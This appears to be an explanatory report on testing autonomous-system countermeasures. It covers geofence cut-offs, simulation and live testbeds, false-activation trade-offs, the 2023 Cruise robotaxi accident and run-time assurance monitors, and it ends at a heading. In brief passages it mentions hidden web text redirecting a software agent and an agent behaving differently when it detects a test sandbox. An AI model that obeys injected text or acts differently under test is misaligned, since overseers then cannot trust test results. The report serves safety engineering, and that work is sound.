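# Testing and certifying countermeasures for autonomous systems before they are fielded

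## Autonomous systems, countermeasures and the places where they are tested

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, uncrewed boats and software agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Many autonomous systems use artificial intelligence, but the definition does not require it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for military test engineers, defines autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and treats AI as one way to carry out that task.

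A countermeasure is a device, program or procedure meant to prevent or limit harm from a failure or a hostile act. In piloted aircraft and ordinary cars, a person at the controls backs up the countermeasures. Without that person, according to the Department of Defense, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the people who design, build and test the machine. They have to find out in advance whether the countermeasure works, because nobody may be able to step in if it fails.

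A drone that carries parcels from a depot to nearby houses can be confined by a geofence, a boundary its operator draws on a map. A small program on board compares the drone's measured position with the boundary several times a second. If the drone strays outside, the program overrides the planned route and forces a landing. This geofence cut-off is one of the simplest countermeasures, but it still depends on a correct position, a quick enough reaction, and a landing that is safer than flying on.

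### Three kinds of countermeasure

The geofence cut-off protects against the drone's own failure, such as a navigation fault or a badly programmed route. A function that sends the drone home when it loses its radio link and an emergency stop button on a warehouse robot serve the same purpose. Most such countermeasures are fail-safes, which put a failing system into a state meant to be less dangerous. Whether that state is less dangerous depends on the surroundings, since a forced landing that does little harm in a field may kill someone on a motorway.

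Other countermeasures protect the system against attack. An attacker can jam a drone by drowning its radio or satellite signals in noise, spoof it by sending false signals that its receiver accepts as genuine, or break into its software. The designer might respond by adding a motion sensor to check the satellite position, or by encrypting the command link. A software agent faces a similar problem when someone hides text in a web page to redirect it. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a worn bearing, an attacker may study the designers' response and try something else.

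Counter-drone systems belong to a third group, equipment that stops hostile autonomous systems. They detect, track, identify or stop unwanted drones, and some are themselves autonomous. The people testing them do not own the hostile drones they must stop, and can only guess what a real intruder would fly.

The groups interact in ways that a test of one countermeasure in isolation misses. If someone spoofs the parcel drone's satellite receiver, the drone may leave the permitted area while its measured position stays inside, so the cut-off does not trigger. Conversely, a false position outside the boundary triggers the cut-off and forces a healthy drone down where a thief is waiting for the parcel. A jammer that cuts an intruding drone's radio link may only trigger that drone's return-home function.

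### The vocabulary of testing

Any test of the parcel drone has to start from its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For example, it might be meant to fly only in daylight, in wind below 10 metres per second and within 5 kilometres of the depot. A faultless record within those limits is not evidence of how the drone would perform at night.

Verification means checking a system against its specification. If the specification requires the drone to begin descending within one second of crossing the boundary, engineers verify the cut-off by flying the drone across and timing how long it takes to start descending. Validation means checking that the system meets the need behind the specification, and the Department of Defense says this should happen in the most realistic environment achievable. If the drone always starts descending within a second but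 lands on the motorway beside the depot, the cut-off passes verification but fails validation.

Engineers also validate simulators by comparing their predictions with physical tests. Pentagon policy further requires that any model that supports a decision be accredited for a specific intended use. A simulator accredited for the drone's flight in gusty wind would need to be reassessed before anyone used it to study the radio link.

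Certification is a formal statement, by an authorized person or body, that a system meets set requirements for a stated use. An aviation authority might certify the parcel drone for flights over farmland but refuse it for a city. The rules on who can certify a system differ by field.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. For example, the team that wrote the cut-off flies the drone at the boundary, finds that it reacts late and rewrites the code. In operational testing, the intended users operate the system under realistic conditions, so the depot's own staff launch the drone with real parcels in the weather of the day. Military programmes have traditionally run these as separate, consecutive stages, but for autonomous systems the Department of Defense wants them to overlap and to continue after acceptance. It also recognises looser trials of early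 prototypes, which it calls experimentation, and says these are for discovery and not for certification.

### Testbeds, from simulation to the open range

A testbed is the whole test arrangement, including the site, simulator, instruments, targets and simulated opponents. Testbeds differ mainly in how much of the arrangement is real.

The Department of Defense distinguishes constructive simulation, in which simulated people operate simulated systems, often faster than real time, from virtual simulation, in which real people operate simulated systems, usually in real time. A constructive simulation is a sensible first step for testing the geofence cut-off. An engineer can send the simulated drone across the boundary many thousands of times overnight, varying the angle and wind, and find the combinations that make it come down late. Cases too dangerous to fly, such as a motor failure above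 a school playground, can be simulated as easily as the others.

Road-vehicle engineers value simulation for the same reasons. *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024), by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, lists cost, safety and scalability as the advantages of simulation for automated driving systems. MITRE says people hesitate to base a safety argument on simulation because they doubt the quality of the inputs and because the driving systems are proprietary. Flight software can be proprietary too, and testers who cannot obtain it have to simulate an approximation. The Department of Defense therefore suggests negotiating access in the contract.

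More fundamentally, a simulator contains only what its makers put in. If nobody modelled how wet trees weaken satellite signals, no number of runs will reveal that the drone's position drifts beside a wood. The Department of Defense warns against relying too heavily on simulated results and treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with the real component. The drone's flight computer sits on a bench while a simulator feeds it the signals its sensors would produce in flight and records the commands it sends to the motors. (The military abbreviation HITL usually stands for "human in the loop", a different concept.) Much of the benefit comes from exposing delays. If the real processor reacts half a second later than the simulated one, a drone flying at 15 metres per second begins its descent 7.5 metres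 further out. Bench tests also expose software crashes and mismatched data formats, but they cannot show how the airframe shakes, how the battery behaves in frost or whether the drone stays upright with a broken propeller.

Mixed live and virtual tests fly a real drone while simulating some of its surroundings. The drone crosses an empty field while its computer receives data about a simulated helicopter or row of houses. The Department of Defense recommends the method for encounters that are too large, complex or risky to stage in full. The method is weakest where the real and simulated parts meet. A real camera cannot capture a simulated helicopter, so testers have to add the helicopter to the camera's output, and the test then leaves out how the lens, glare and dirt would affect the helicopter's image.

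Britain has tried running virtual and live trials side by side. *Virtual testing conducted alongside live activity at AWE*, from the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes two weeks of trials with an infantry battalion at Copehill Down, a training site in southern England. While the Army ran a live experiment, soldiers used Dstl's Virtual Proving Ground to try out simulated equipment, including surveillance drones, an armed vehicle that can run without a crew, and a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles before it attacks. Dstl wanted evidence that the live experiment could not supply, chiefly on usefulness, mental workload and early tactics. It is reasonable to study these on a virtual range, but they have little bearing on whether a safeguard works.

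Testers can also fly an aircraft's software on a stand-in before risking the finished aircraft. The Department of Defense describes a progression from physics models to a small uncrewed aircraft, then to the X-62A VISTA, a converted fighter, and finally to the operational platform. The parcel drone's flight computer could make its first crossings of the boundary in a cheap foam airframe. These flights would test the computer's actual decisions, but they would measure the foam airframe's stopping distances rather than the parcel drone's.

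On an instrumented range or track, the real machine runs under real physical conditions while independent instruments record what happens. If the parcel drone's own log is the only record of its position, the navigation error that defeats the cut-off will also corrupt the evidence. Purdue University's *AIrTonomy* project deals with this by motion capture, in which outside cameras track the aircraft. It brings together four such facilities, indoor and outdoor, within a 15-mile triangular corridor, and plans digital twins (software copies of the physical set-up) so that researchers elsewhere can run experiments. Mcity, a 32-acre track for automated vehicles at the University of Michigan, has begun offering remote testing in a partnership with MITRE, as Hope (2024) reported in *Digital Testing Ground Set to Speed up Rollout of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

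The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, invited five companies to a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025 to fly drones and test radios against simulated jamming. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. At first they struggled to hold targets and follow their routes, but several improved during the trial. Jamming was only part of the cause, since some of the technology was also less mature than DIU expected. The trial is therefore good evidence for testing outdoors early, though it shows little about how well the systems resist jamming.

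Range trials are few because each flight takes time and money, and each site has only one climate and one landscape. Repeating the same trial can also hide faults. The Automotive Research Center's *Virtual Engineering Evaluation Tests (VEET) for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, a project with the US Army, is based on the concern that static, narrowly defined scenarios lead to overfitting, where a system does well on the test but badly elsewhere. For example, a parcel drone that is always tested against the same straight boundary in the same field could pass for years with a cut-off that mishandles curved boundaries.

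The equivalent of a test range for software agents is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which an agent can act without reaching outside systems. The agent can delete dummy files or send dummy payments. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes one ambitious design. In March 2026, DIU asked industry for a test harness that would accept any contractor's AI, reproduce network breakdowns on demand, attack the model automatically with hostile prompts, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Tests in a sandbox can be repeated exactly, which is impossible on an outdoor range. However, a sandbox cannot fully reproduce live systems and live users, and an agent that detects the artificiality may behave differently in it.

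### New and planned proving grounds

Much of the current construction of test sites in the United States responds to a shortage of places to fly. Albon found that most small firms cannot get onto a range with realistic interference, and any test that disturbs GPS or communications signals needs approval under military and civilian spectrum rules. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wants more open-air range space and better integration of it, for unmanned systems and other uses.

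The Army took the most concrete step in August 2026, when it opened test ranges to private companies. According to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026), even companies without an existing government contract can now request time at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, West Cibola Range in Arizona, Camp Shelby in Mississippi, Camp Grayling in Michigan and a range complex in Morocco. They apply through a website and a staff member helps with scheduling, though the Army guarantees neither the site nor the date. Sampson (2026) reports in *Army opens test ranges to private industry* that West Cibola, a newly opened part of Yuma Proving Ground, takes only drone and counter-drone work for now. The Army scheduled a week of electronic interference at Camp Grayling in September, modelled on conditions in Ukraine, and expected to repeat it every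 quarter.

The access is for companies' internal research, development and experimentation. One general described the process as "fly, fail, fix, fly". In the terms used above, this is experimentation and developmental testing. A company that gets a drone working at Dugway has learned something useful, but the testing does not certify the drone.

Special Operations Command's plan for Stennis Space Center, a NASA site in Mississippi, is at a much earlier stage. The site has a large restricted airspace, access to waterways and few neighbours, Sampson reported. USSOCOM's *JATF Autonomous Warfare Proving Ground* (2026), the notice it posted in May, describes a large shared facility that needs repair and has minimal staff. The command wants to renovate it, connect it to nearby ranges, add electronic warfare equipment and build laboratories for each domain, covering operations "from seabed to low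 earth orbit". According to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks autonomous warfare proving ground* (2026), the computing systems would either run models on site or move range data quickly to high-performance computers for mixed live and virtual tests.

Some activity at Stennis predates the notice. Liberty Alliance's *Unmanned Testing, Training and Innovation Center (UTTIC)* advertised a March 2026 demonstration there of drones working together. USSOCOM scheduled a meeting with industry for July and pitches from selected bidders for 20 to 22 October, after which negotiations could begin. No award appears to have become public by early December, and the full capability, with permanent staff and training courses, has no published date.

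The proposal with the least to show is the "AI and Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" at the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) reported that the White House's AI Action Plan called for it in July 2025. Work was to start with scoping the technical, geographic, security and resourcing requirements. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* noted that the plan recommends actions but does not order them. It also noted an ambiguity, since "virtual" suggests a simulation while "geographic" requirements suggest a place.

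No facility under that name seems to have followed, but Congress has acted on a related idea. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) required the Pentagon to set up a task force on AI sandboxes by April 2026. The task force must identify what the department's users need, list existing sandboxes and match the two. The department's chief digital and AI officer chairs it, and Soldier Systems Daily (2026) reported that this officer's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. The law defines a sandbox by its isolation from operational systems, but the purposes it lists are mostly familiarisation, training and faster adoption. It also lists testing, but sets no standard for what a test should establish.

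Two later initiatives take a similar approach. In September 2026, the Navy opened a centre in Virginia to develop robotic systems, where it will test them at sea, against simulated threats and with degraded communications. According to Ceder (2026), in *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*, systems that achieve their goal will go forward and the Navy will retire the others. In October, the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The programme will judge them by their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. This is a fair way to judge whether a system can carry out its mission, but a weak test of its safeguards. A parcel drone that completes every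 delivery never uses its geofence cut-off, so testers have to make it stray on purpose to find out whether the cut-off works.

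## What a countermeasure has to be shown to do

The claim that a parcel drone's geofence cut-off "works" is too vague to test. Even if the cut-off triggers every time testers make the drone stray on purpose, they need separate evidence to show whether it triggers soon enough, whether the forced landing does less harm than the stray would have done, and how often it will bring down drones that are flying where they should.

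### Four claims instead of one

Engineers call an occasion on which a system needs its countermeasure a demand. For the cut-off, every stray is a demand. A missed activation means that the countermeasure does not act on a demand, or acts too late. A false activation means that it acts without a demand. In these terms, "it works" breaks down into four claims:

- The countermeasure acts when there is a demand.
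- It acts in time.
- It leaves the system, and the people around it, safer than before.
- It rarely acts when there is no demand.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide to military testing from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, says that testers of any system must identify its tasks, measurable outcomes for those tasks, the conditions likely to affect the outcomes, and test points that allow inferences across those conditions. The four claims need different test points. Staged strays show whether the cut-off acts on demand, but they include no normal flights, so they provide no evidence about false activations. To measure those, testers have to fly ordinary deliveries, or replay recordings of them through the software, and count how often the cut-off triggers. To find out whether the cut-off makes people safer, they have to compare the same strays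 with it on and off, which usually requires a simulator.

Showing that a countermeasure acts in time requires a deadline, and the deadline depends on the conditions. Suppose a motorway lies 60 metres beyond the boundary. The drone flies at 15 metres per second, and once the cut-off triggers, it brakes to a hover within 30 metres and descends vertically. If the cut-off takes one second to react, as specified, the drone covers 15 metres before braking and stops 15 metres short of the motorway. A tailwind of 5 metres per second, well within the operational design domain, raises the drone's ground speed to 20 metres per second. It then covers 20 metres before braking and about 53 metres while braking, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The drone comes down on the motorway even though the cut-off still meets its specification.

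### The chain from detection to a safe state

To prevent harm, the cut-off has to detect the stray, decide on the right response, act in time and bring the drone to a safe state. The probability that all of this happens is a product:

P(success) = P(detect) × P(decide correctly | detect) × P(act in time | detect and decide correctly) × P(safe state | detect, decide correctly and act in time)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the four probabilities are 99.8%, 99.7%, 99.5% and 99%. The first three multiply to 99%, which is the share of strays that the cut-off catches. The fourth is 99% because one forced landing in a hundred hurts someone, and it brings the product down to 98%. Each added step can only lower the result, so a countermeasure made of several good parts may still be mediocre.

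Each probability has to be conditional on what has already happened, which is easy to get wrong when different teams test different steps. Suppose one team tests forced landings in all weathers and finds that 99% are harmless. If drones stray mostly in strong wind, and only 90% of landings in strong wind are harmless, the right figure for the last step is nearer 90%. An unconditional figure can also be too low, because a drone that has detected its own stray probably has a good position fix, which also helps it find a clear landing spot.

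Measuring each step separately also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. Porter and colleagues point out that a final outcome has many causes, so it may not reflect the quality of the decision. They recommend recording intermediate outcomes, preferably on a continuous scale. For the cut-off, testers could record how many metres short of the motorway the drone landed. Ten landings 2 metres short and ten landings 40 metres short would both count as ten passes, but only the second set would be reassuring.

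### What false activations cost

Suppose the depot's drones make a million flights. One flight in 10,000 strays, and every stray does harm, so without the cut-off 100 flights would do harm. The cut-off catches 99% of strays and also fires falsely on 1% of normal flights. It therefore prevents harm from 99 flights but forces down the drone on 9,999 normal flights.

Whether the cut-off does more good than harm depends on how often forced landings hurt someone. If 1% of them do, the cut-off causes about 100 harms and prevents 99. Including the one stray it misses, the total is 102 harms, slightly worse than having no cut-off. The table changes one assumption at a time.

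| Assumption changed | Harms without the cut-off | Harms from missed strays | Harms from forced landings | Total with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 101 | 102 |
| Catches every stray | 100 | 0 | 101 | 101 |
| Fires falsely on 0.1% of normal flights | 100 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.1% of forced landings hurt someone | 100 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| One flight in 1,000 strays | 1,000 | 10 | 110 | 120 |

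Detecting every stray achieves almost nothing. Reducing false activations to a tenth removes most of the harm, as does making landings gentler. The cut-off in the last row is unchanged, but it is clearly worth having because the drones stray more often. A crude cut-off that would be useless on a reliable drone can therefore be justified on an unreliable one.

For acceptance criteria, this means that the limit on false activations has to come from the frequency of demands and the danger of the response. Let *s* be the chance that a flight strays, *c* the share of strays that the cut-off catches, and *h* the chance that a forced landing hurts someone. When *s* and *h* are small, the cut-off does more good than harm only if its false-activation rate is below roughly *s* × *c* ÷ *h*. Here that is just under 1% of flights. To reduce total harm by nine-tenths, the cut-off could fire falsely on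 no more than about one normal flight in 1,250. A requirement of "99% accuracy", which sounds strict, would have let through a cut-off that does no good. (How many flights it takes to demonstrate such a rate is a separate problem, covered under sample sizes.)

The calculation treats all harms as equal, but they may not be. If straying onto the motorway typically kills someone and a bad landing typically causes a bruise, 102 harms with the cut-off could be much better than 100 without it.

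Aviation engineers make a similar comparison with the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the countermeasure divided by the probability without it. A value below 1 means the countermeasure helps. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten is thought to end in a collision. If the drone's harms are counted instead of near mid-air collisions, its risk ratio is 1.02.

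*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), a simulation study of how well pilots avoid each other by sight, divides the risk ratio into two parts. The unresolved part covers events that the countermeasure failed to prevent, and the induced part covers events that it caused. For the drone, the unresolved part is 0.02 and the induced part is 1.00. These two figures are more useful to an engineer than their total because they show that the cut-off causes nearly all the remaining harm.

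Even harmless false activations matter. Collision-avoidance engineers count the alerts pilots receive in safe encounters, because unnecessary alerts may cause fatigue and distrust. A depot manager who loses one delivery in a hundred to a false alarm would have similar reasons to widen the boundary or disable the cut-off.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a fail-safe in a driverless taxi made an accident in San Francisco worse. The car belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the events in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

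A human driver in the lane next to a Cruise car hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise had programmed two main responses to a collision: an emergency stop, after which the car should stay put, for severe collisions, and pulling over for milder ones. To select one, the software had to determine where the car had been hit, using the tracks of nearby objects from just before the impact. The pedestrian was lying so low and so close to the car that its lidar (laser sensors) detected only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and selected the pull-over response. The car was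 already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but because of a map error the software did not accept that position. The car stopped again only because her body resisted its motion and the wheels began to turn at different rates, which the software treated as a malfunction. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

The car detected the collision and responded almost instantly, but it made the wrong decision and ended up in a worse state than before. This disproved the claim that the countermeasure leaves the system safer. The car would still have passed a test that checked only whether it responded to a collision and how fast. The pull-over could also be called a false activation, since a car that has already stopped in the outermost lane does not need to pull over. Testers have to decide in advance whether they are assessing the whole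 response to a collision or just the pull-over, because the same event is a wrong decision in the first case and a false activation in the second.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent analysis by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises the idea behind the manoeuvre. The industry says a failing car should reach a "minimal risk condition", but the term means only a stable stop, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. In this case, remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Waiting for them can block traffic, and stationary robotaxis had been drawing public criticism for blocking San Francisco's streets. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have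 influenced the design, which is plausible but unproven.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that it needed to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane, but it started 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, noting that the car had earlier accelerated towards her while she crossed its lane. They agree about the dragging, since Exponent says an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating.

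There are reasons to be careful with the investigation reports. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main report, had both Cruise and GM as clients, and Koopman notes that Exponent's attached report is heavily redacted. However, the account of the dragging is unflattering to Cruise, and the company told its safety regulator much the same.

A fairly simple test could have exposed the problem. Testers could have laid a dummy in the car's path on a closed track, low enough to be mostly hidden from the lidar, let the car hit it at moderate speed, and checked whether the car then stayed still. They could have repeated the test in simulation with different postures, points of impact and map errors. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes extensive simulations of comparable circumstances, but the company ran them after the accident. Those simulations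 led to a software update that, according to Cruise, would have kept the car stationary.

More driving would have been a poor substitute. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the chance of at least one such collision was between about 5% and 40% on that estimate.

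Some Cruise staff considered the sequence of events, in which a second car threw a pedestrian across a lane, too far-fetched to plan for. Koopman quotes the phrase "insane hypothetical" from the investigation. But the test required only the thought that someone might be under the autonomous car after a collision. A person can end up there in many ways, and the right response is the same for nearly all of them.

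California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then paused its driverless fleet and recalled the software in 950 cars. In August 2024 it issued another recall, covering 1,194 cars, for a separate fault that was a clear case of false activation. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) records that the cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

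The criminal case concerned Cruise's honesty, not its engineering. In November 2024, the company admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The following month, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work and merge Cruise's technical team with its own. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased business and that none of its driving systems remained on public roads.

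### When no state is safe

Cruise's car would have done better to stay where it was, but sometimes a failing system has no good option. A driverless car that loses its sensors on a level crossing can stop in front of a train or keep driving without them. A drone whose battery fails over a crowd can land on people or try to reach open ground and risk falling on them.

Fail-safe designs often rank responses by how much of the machine still works. Exponent's report reproduces Cruise's five-level scale. At the mildest level, the car finished its shift. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering out of high-risk areas such as intersections. At the fifth, when the main driving system had failed entirely, it stopped quickly in its lane. That is reasonable on most streets, but the scale describes the car's condition and not its location, so the same response on a level crossing would leave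 the car on the rails.

In such cases the claim to test is that the system chooses the least harmful option available. Suppose the drone has a 30% chance of hurting someone if it lands in the crowd at once. Flying on to an empty car park takes 20 seconds. If the battery lasts, landing there carries a 1% risk, but if it dies on the way, the drone drops out of control and has a 60% chance of hurting someone. If the battery has a 5% chance of dying, flying on carries a total risk of about 4% and is clearly better. If the battery has a 60% chance of dying, the total risk is about 36% and the drone should land at once. The two options are equally risky when the battery's chance of dying is about 49%.

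Testers should find out how well the drone can estimate its remaining battery life. If the drone cannot distinguish a 5% chance of failure from a 60% chance, no rule for choosing between the options will work reliably. Testers also need to agree on the right choice before each trial, because if they wait for the outcome, they will be tempted to approve a reckless decision that happened to end well.

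Designers can also keep a system in poor condition from entering such places. Rocket engineers do this with a gate, which the FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes as a "conditional limit", a safety limit that a vehicle may fly through unless a critical measurement is outside its expected range or indicates that the vehicle cannot complete a useful mission. The parcel drone could check its battery, motors and position before crossing the motorway, and turn back if anything looked wrong. A driverless car could wait to cross the rails until there was room on the far side.

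A gate is easy to test, because testers can bring the drone to the edge of the motorway with a weak battery and see whether it turns back. The gate cannot prevent a fault that begins during the crossing, but it can make one very unlikely. If a sudden fault occurs once in 1,000 flying hours, the chance of one during a particular four-second crossing is about one in a million. Someone with the authority to do so must accept or refuse the remaining risk, since no test can remove it.

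### One score or several thresholds

Combining all of this into a single score, such as total harms or the risk ratio, hides trade-offs, including some that most people would reject if they saw them.

Suppose half of the original million flights are over farmland and half are over a town. Forced landings hurt someone 0.1% of the time on farmland and 1.9% of the time in the town, which averages 1%. The total is still 102 harms with the cut-off and 100 without. But the cut-off reduces harms on farmland from 50 to about 6 and raises them in the town from 50 to about 96. Concluding that it makes no difference would therefore be wrong in both places. The score also doesn't show who gets hurt. The cut-off protects people on the motorway but increases the risk to people under the normal route, who might reasonably object.

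The usual reply is to set a threshold for each claim in each condition. By the formula above, the cut-off breaks even at a false-activation rate of about 10% on farmland but only 0.5% in the town. A cut-off with a 1% rate is therefore worth using over farmland but not on the town route until it is improved. Aviation already has narrow thresholds of this kind. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) cites a target risk ratio of 0.18, set by the standards body ASTM, for small drones meeting cooperative aircraft, which transmit their position. The target does not cover aircraft that don't transmit. The paper also plots risk ratio against alert rate, which shows how much each system reduces risk relative to how often it alerts.

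Separate thresholds have their own problems. Each condition needs its own trials, so a team that divides its conditions too finely will have too few trials in each. Thresholds are also little help in choosing between designs that both pass. If one cut-off misses fewer strays and another has fewer false activations, the buyer still has to weigh one kind of harm against the other. A total is useful for that, provided the buyer also sees its parts.

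On balance, separate thresholds seem better for deciding whether to field a system at all. A countermeasure that makes one group of people much less safe should not pass because its average result is good. The people responsible should also set the thresholds before testing begins, because a team that has seen the results can nearly always find a weighting under which its system passes.

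## Testing fail-safes and run-time monitors by introducing faults

To check whether a countermeasure meets its thresholds, testers need situations in which it should act, and these are rare in ordinary flying. If one parcel flight in 10,000 strays, a depot that makes 100 flights a day will see a stray about once every 100 days. Testers can create these situations whenever they want through fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault to see whether the countermeasure responds correctly.

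The geofence cut-off is a small example of run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks an untrusted controller and switches control to a simpler, trusted one when a limit is near. Engineers also use this method for controllers that contain machine learning, because nobody can check in advance how such a controller will behave in every situation.

### How run-time assurance works

Suppose the depot replaces the drone's route-following program with a neural network that flies better in gusty wind. The network is the untrusted controller. The trusted backup is a short program that brakes the drone to a hover and lands it. Several times a second, the drone's computer goes through the same steps:

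1. The network proposes a command, such as flying north at 15 metres per second.
2. The monitor takes the drone's position and speed and calculates whether the backup could still stop it short of the motorway.
3. If there is room to spare, a switch passes the network's command to the motors.
4. If the margin has run out, the switch connects the motors to the backup instead.
5. If the backup brings the drone back to a safe position, the monitor may return control to the network.

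The monitor needs a separate rule for returning control. If it hands control back at the same distance where it took over, the network may fly straight back to the limit, and the two controllers will alternate several times a second, which engineers call chattering. A common remedy is to take over at, say, 50 metres from the motorway and return control only beyond 80 metres. Some backups never return control, and a drone that has made a forced landing should probably wait for a person to inspect it.

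*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) also describes filters, which change an unsafe command as little as possible instead of switching to another controller. A filter might cut the drone's northward speed from 15 to 9 metres per second and let the delivery continue. Filters interrupt the mission less than switches and can enforce several limits at once, but they are harder to check, need access to low-level commands and have to solve an optimisation problem during flight.

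### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The design comes from the Simplex architecture, which combines two algorithms to give a system the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others on upgrading control software while it is running. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, applied the idea to aerospace in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

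Sha also argued against trying to achieve reliability by building several diverse versions of a complex program and hoping that they fail at different times. According to Foo's summary in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the degree of diversity matters less than having a simple, reliable component that can carry out the critical functions. For the parcel drone, one short program that can brake and land may be worth more than three elaborate navigation programs.

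The aviation version is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). It is meant mainly for uncrewed aircraft with components that never went through the normal aviation assurance process, such as learned software or parts from the car industry. The designer must surround the untrusted component with four trusted ones: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and at least one recovery function, or backup. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, the trusted components need the level of assurance required for the untrusted component's job. If a navigation error could kill people, the monitor and the backup must meet the strictest level, although the backup may fly less well.

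ASTM separates two limits that people easily confuse. The aircraft must never cross the predefined bounds, such as the edge of the motorway. The trigger threshold lies inside those bounds, and crossing it activates the backup. An aircraft between the two is in the recovery region, and the system has failed only if the aircraft crosses the predefined bounds.

The designer also has to work out where the protection applies. Let *M* be all the operating points at which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *R* all those at which at least one backup can keep the aircraft safe. The coverage is the overlap:

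Coverage = *M* ∩ *R*

ASTM forbids using the system outside the conditions in which both its monitor and its backup work. For example, if a drone's monitor works in any wind but its backup can land only in winds up to 10 metres per second, the drone is covered only up to 10 metres per second, and adding a second monitor would not raise that limit.

The designer also has to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts during the handover, have the backup's output ready when it is selected, and detect failures in the trusted components themselves. However, ASTM only recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing chattering. Because false activations can do so much harm, a buyer would be sensible to make both compulsory. The standard also leaves the choice of tests to the designer, who has to turn its requirements into a specification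 and then verify and validate it.

### Calculating the switching limit

For the parcel drone, the trigger threshold is a braking distance with allowances added. If the drone approaches the motorway at ground speed *v*, the total delay before braking is *t*, the braking deceleration is *a* and the position may be wrong by up to *e*, the backup has to take over at a distance of at least

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*) + *e*

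The drone brakes from 15 metres per second within 30 metres, which means a deceleration of 3.75 metres per second squared.

| Ground speed | Delay | Position error | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1 s | 3 m | 26 m |
| 15 m/s | 1 s | 3 m | 48 m |
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 3 m | 76 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m | 66 m |
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 10 m | 83 m |

At 20 metres per second, the backup would have to take control 16 metres before the drone reached the depot's boundary, which is 60 metres from the motorway. Halving the delay would save only 10 metres, so the drone would still need to fly slower or brake harder.

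An error in measured speed can affect the threshold more than expected, because speed affects both the distance travelled during the delay and the braking distance. At 20 metres per second, underestimating the speed by 1 metre per second makes the threshold about 6 metres too short. If the monitor mistakenly used airspeed in a tailwind of 5 metres per second, the threshold would be 28 metres too short.

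With a fixed threshold of 100 metres, the cut-off would force down every drone delivering to a house 65 metres from the motorway. A threshold that the monitor recalculates from the current speed causes fewer false activations. It would let a drone approach that house at 18 metres per second but not at 20. ASTM permits such moving thresholds but warns that they may be imprecise and may need a safety margin.

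### Can the complex controller go unverified?

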